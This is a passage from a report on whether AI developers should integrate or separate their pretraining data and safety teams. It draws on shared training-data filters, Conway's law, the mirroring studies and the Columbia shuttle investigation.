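A single team can also fail without anyone noticing, because a leader who weighs both safety and pretraining goals may decide between them without telling anyone. When the teams are separate and a data team refuses a safety team's request, both sides know they disagree, and either can take the dispute to a senior manager.

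Large developers can get some of the benefits of integration by moving people between teams. According to Mathur, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running finished models. It was then moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. People who have worked on pretraining know how to run experiments on the pretraining system and whom to ask for help. But some of them will have gone to security projects unrelated to data, and the transfers added nobody with a safety background to the teams that choose the training text. Moving safety researchers into the data team would add that background, though they might come to share the team's goals after being judged by them for a few years.

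### Filters and data from an outside institute

An outside institute could develop and test a filter once and offer it to every developer. Each developer would still decide whether to use it, but its data team would have less work and a published test to rely on.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a list of research priorities, recommends shared filters, one kind to keep weapons information out of training data and another to remove child sexual abuse material. For models that anyone can download, it describes careful selection of the training data as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write it, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Stephen Casper, one of the three lead writers, had worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the recommendation is not fully independent of that study.

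Companies already share filters for child abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, distributes digital fingerprints of known images, and companies can search their data for matches without anyone looking at the pictures. Bengio and colleagues regard the science in this area as fairly mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. Weapons information is harder to filter. The same fact can appear in thousands of different documents, many of them legitimate, so a filter has to judge what the text means.

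That judgement may not transfer from one developer's data to another's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 document in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of a million documents, it removes 950 dangerous ones and 19,980 harmless ones. The developer loses about 2% of its text, and about 95% of what it loses is harmless. If another developer uses far more biology papers, and the filter therefore wrongly flags 10% of its harmless documents, it loses about 101,000 documents, or 10% of its text. That developer would have good reason to refuse a filter that the first could accept.

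A filter can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the dangerous knowledge in place, as Anthropic's doubly checked filter did despite good classifier scores. A company would therefore still need to run its own trials even if an institute had published a test.

The institute could learn from those trials if the company reported how much text the filter removed and how the model's scores changed. Companies may be reluctant to share even that. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi notes that they haven't fully kept the promise, partly to protect their intellectual property. The data mixture is one of the things they guard most closely.

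Sharing finished text is simpler. OpenAI's experiment with documents released by Tice and colleagues is the clearest public case of a large developer testing pretraining-style safety data made by outsiders. An outside institute can write good documents about AI in general, but OpenAI's weak results, next to Anthropic's better ones, suggest that it can't easily match them to a company's later training.

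Shared filters have other risks. If every developer uses the same one, all of their models have the same gaps, and publishing the filter's word list would help people write text that gets past it. Someone also has to keep the filter up to date.

Agreed standards might help with adoption. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It isn't known whether the body would cover training data.

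### The case for integration

The best-known argument for joining the teams comes from software design. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that an organisation tends to design systems that copy its own pattern of communication, a claim later known as Conway's law. In his example, eight people had to write two compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Five of them wrote a compiler that ran in five phases, and the other three wrote one that ran in three.

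If it holds for AI developers, a company with separate pretraining and safety teams will tend to produce a model whose safety features are separate too. The refusals and deployment filters described earlier fit this prediction. So does the lack of safety text in main pretraining runs, since adding it would require the two teams to talk regularly.

A broader version, called the mirroring hypothesis, predicts that the ties between people on a project will match the technical dependencies in their work. Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 empirical studies of it in 2016. A 2010 version of their review covered 102 studies and found support in 69%. Support was strongest within single firms, weaker across firms and weakest in open collaborative projects such as open-source software.

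These studies are more useful as a warning than as an argument for merging the teams. Teams can match the technology because the organisation shaped the product, as Conway argued, or because managers divided people according to the work. AI developers may have divided their staff to fit the work. A base model is a finished file that one team can hand to another, so splitting the staff at that point avoids many meetings. Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save people's limited attention.

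Separating pretraining and safety teams works badly if their work is more interdependent than managers assumed. Tice and colleagues found evidence suggesting such a dependency, since differences in pretraining data still affected a small model's behaviour after post-training. Colfer and Baldwin describe a similar problem, in which a firm organised around its current product overlooks changes in how the parts fit together. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found an example in 1990, showing that makers of equipment for printing computer chips repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation of machines changed how familiar components interacted.

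Colfer and Baldwin found that in industries where technology changes quickly, firms often do better with partial mirroring, in which people know more about neighbouring work than their own tasks require. An AI company could do this without merging teams, for example by giving safety researchers access to trial-run models or posting a few researchers to the data team. Open collaborative projects are another of their exceptions to mirroring. Contributors often work on closely connected parts without belonging to the same organisation, because everyone can see and change the whole design. AI companies could give safety staff a similar view of the data mixture, though they would have to relax their internal secrecy.

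The comparison does not address authority. Most of the research concerns people who need to coordinate to make a working product, a problem that a shared office or better tools can solve. A data team and a safety team may understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whether to give up four benchmark points for fewer harmful answers.

### The case for independence

Supporters of independent safety staff can point to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The damaged shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

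The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that foam had come loose on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. NASA's managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem because earlier shuttles had survived them. The Board also criticised how NASA was organised. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule and could waive its own technical requirements. Safety staff depended on the programme for funding, and those at the key meetings were mostly passive.

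The Board recommended an independent technical authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would also analyse hazards across the whole system, decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

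Part of this applies to pretraining. A data team that uses its own benchmarks to decide on a safety change is like a programme that waives its own requirements. Each model that turns out fine after post-training can also make a doubtful data mixture look safe, as each successful landing made the foam look safe. The recommendation on funding applies directly, because a safety team that has to ask the pretraining team for trial runs can test only what that team allows.

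OpenAI's proposed reviewers for reinforcement learning have only some of this independence. The head of safety can stop a run, but reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. The Board would probably have wanted a reviewer whose funding and career didn't depend on the people who build the models.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. The shuttle had a fixed design and detailed specifications, so an authority could check whether foam was coming off when it shouldn't. A data mixture has no equivalent specification, and the developer often can't tell what harm a document has done. Safety researchers have already reversed their advice on alignment research in the training data. An authority modelled on the Board's proposal might enforce a mistaken rule for years, which is the danger Shah saw in binding commitments.

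An independent authority is also better at rejecting training plans than at designing them. It could refuse to let a run begin without a tested weapons filter, which would suit a subject where experts broadly agree on what to remove. Writing synthetic documents that make a model behave well is closer to research. It involves many failed attempts and frequent trial runs, and it needs the close contact between safety and pretraining staff that supporters of integration recommend. A developer could have the authority check filters and a mixed team write the synthetic documents. Even for filters, the authority would need a standard to enforce, such as a limit on how much a model may know about making a pathogen, and it would probably need pretraining staff to help write that standard.
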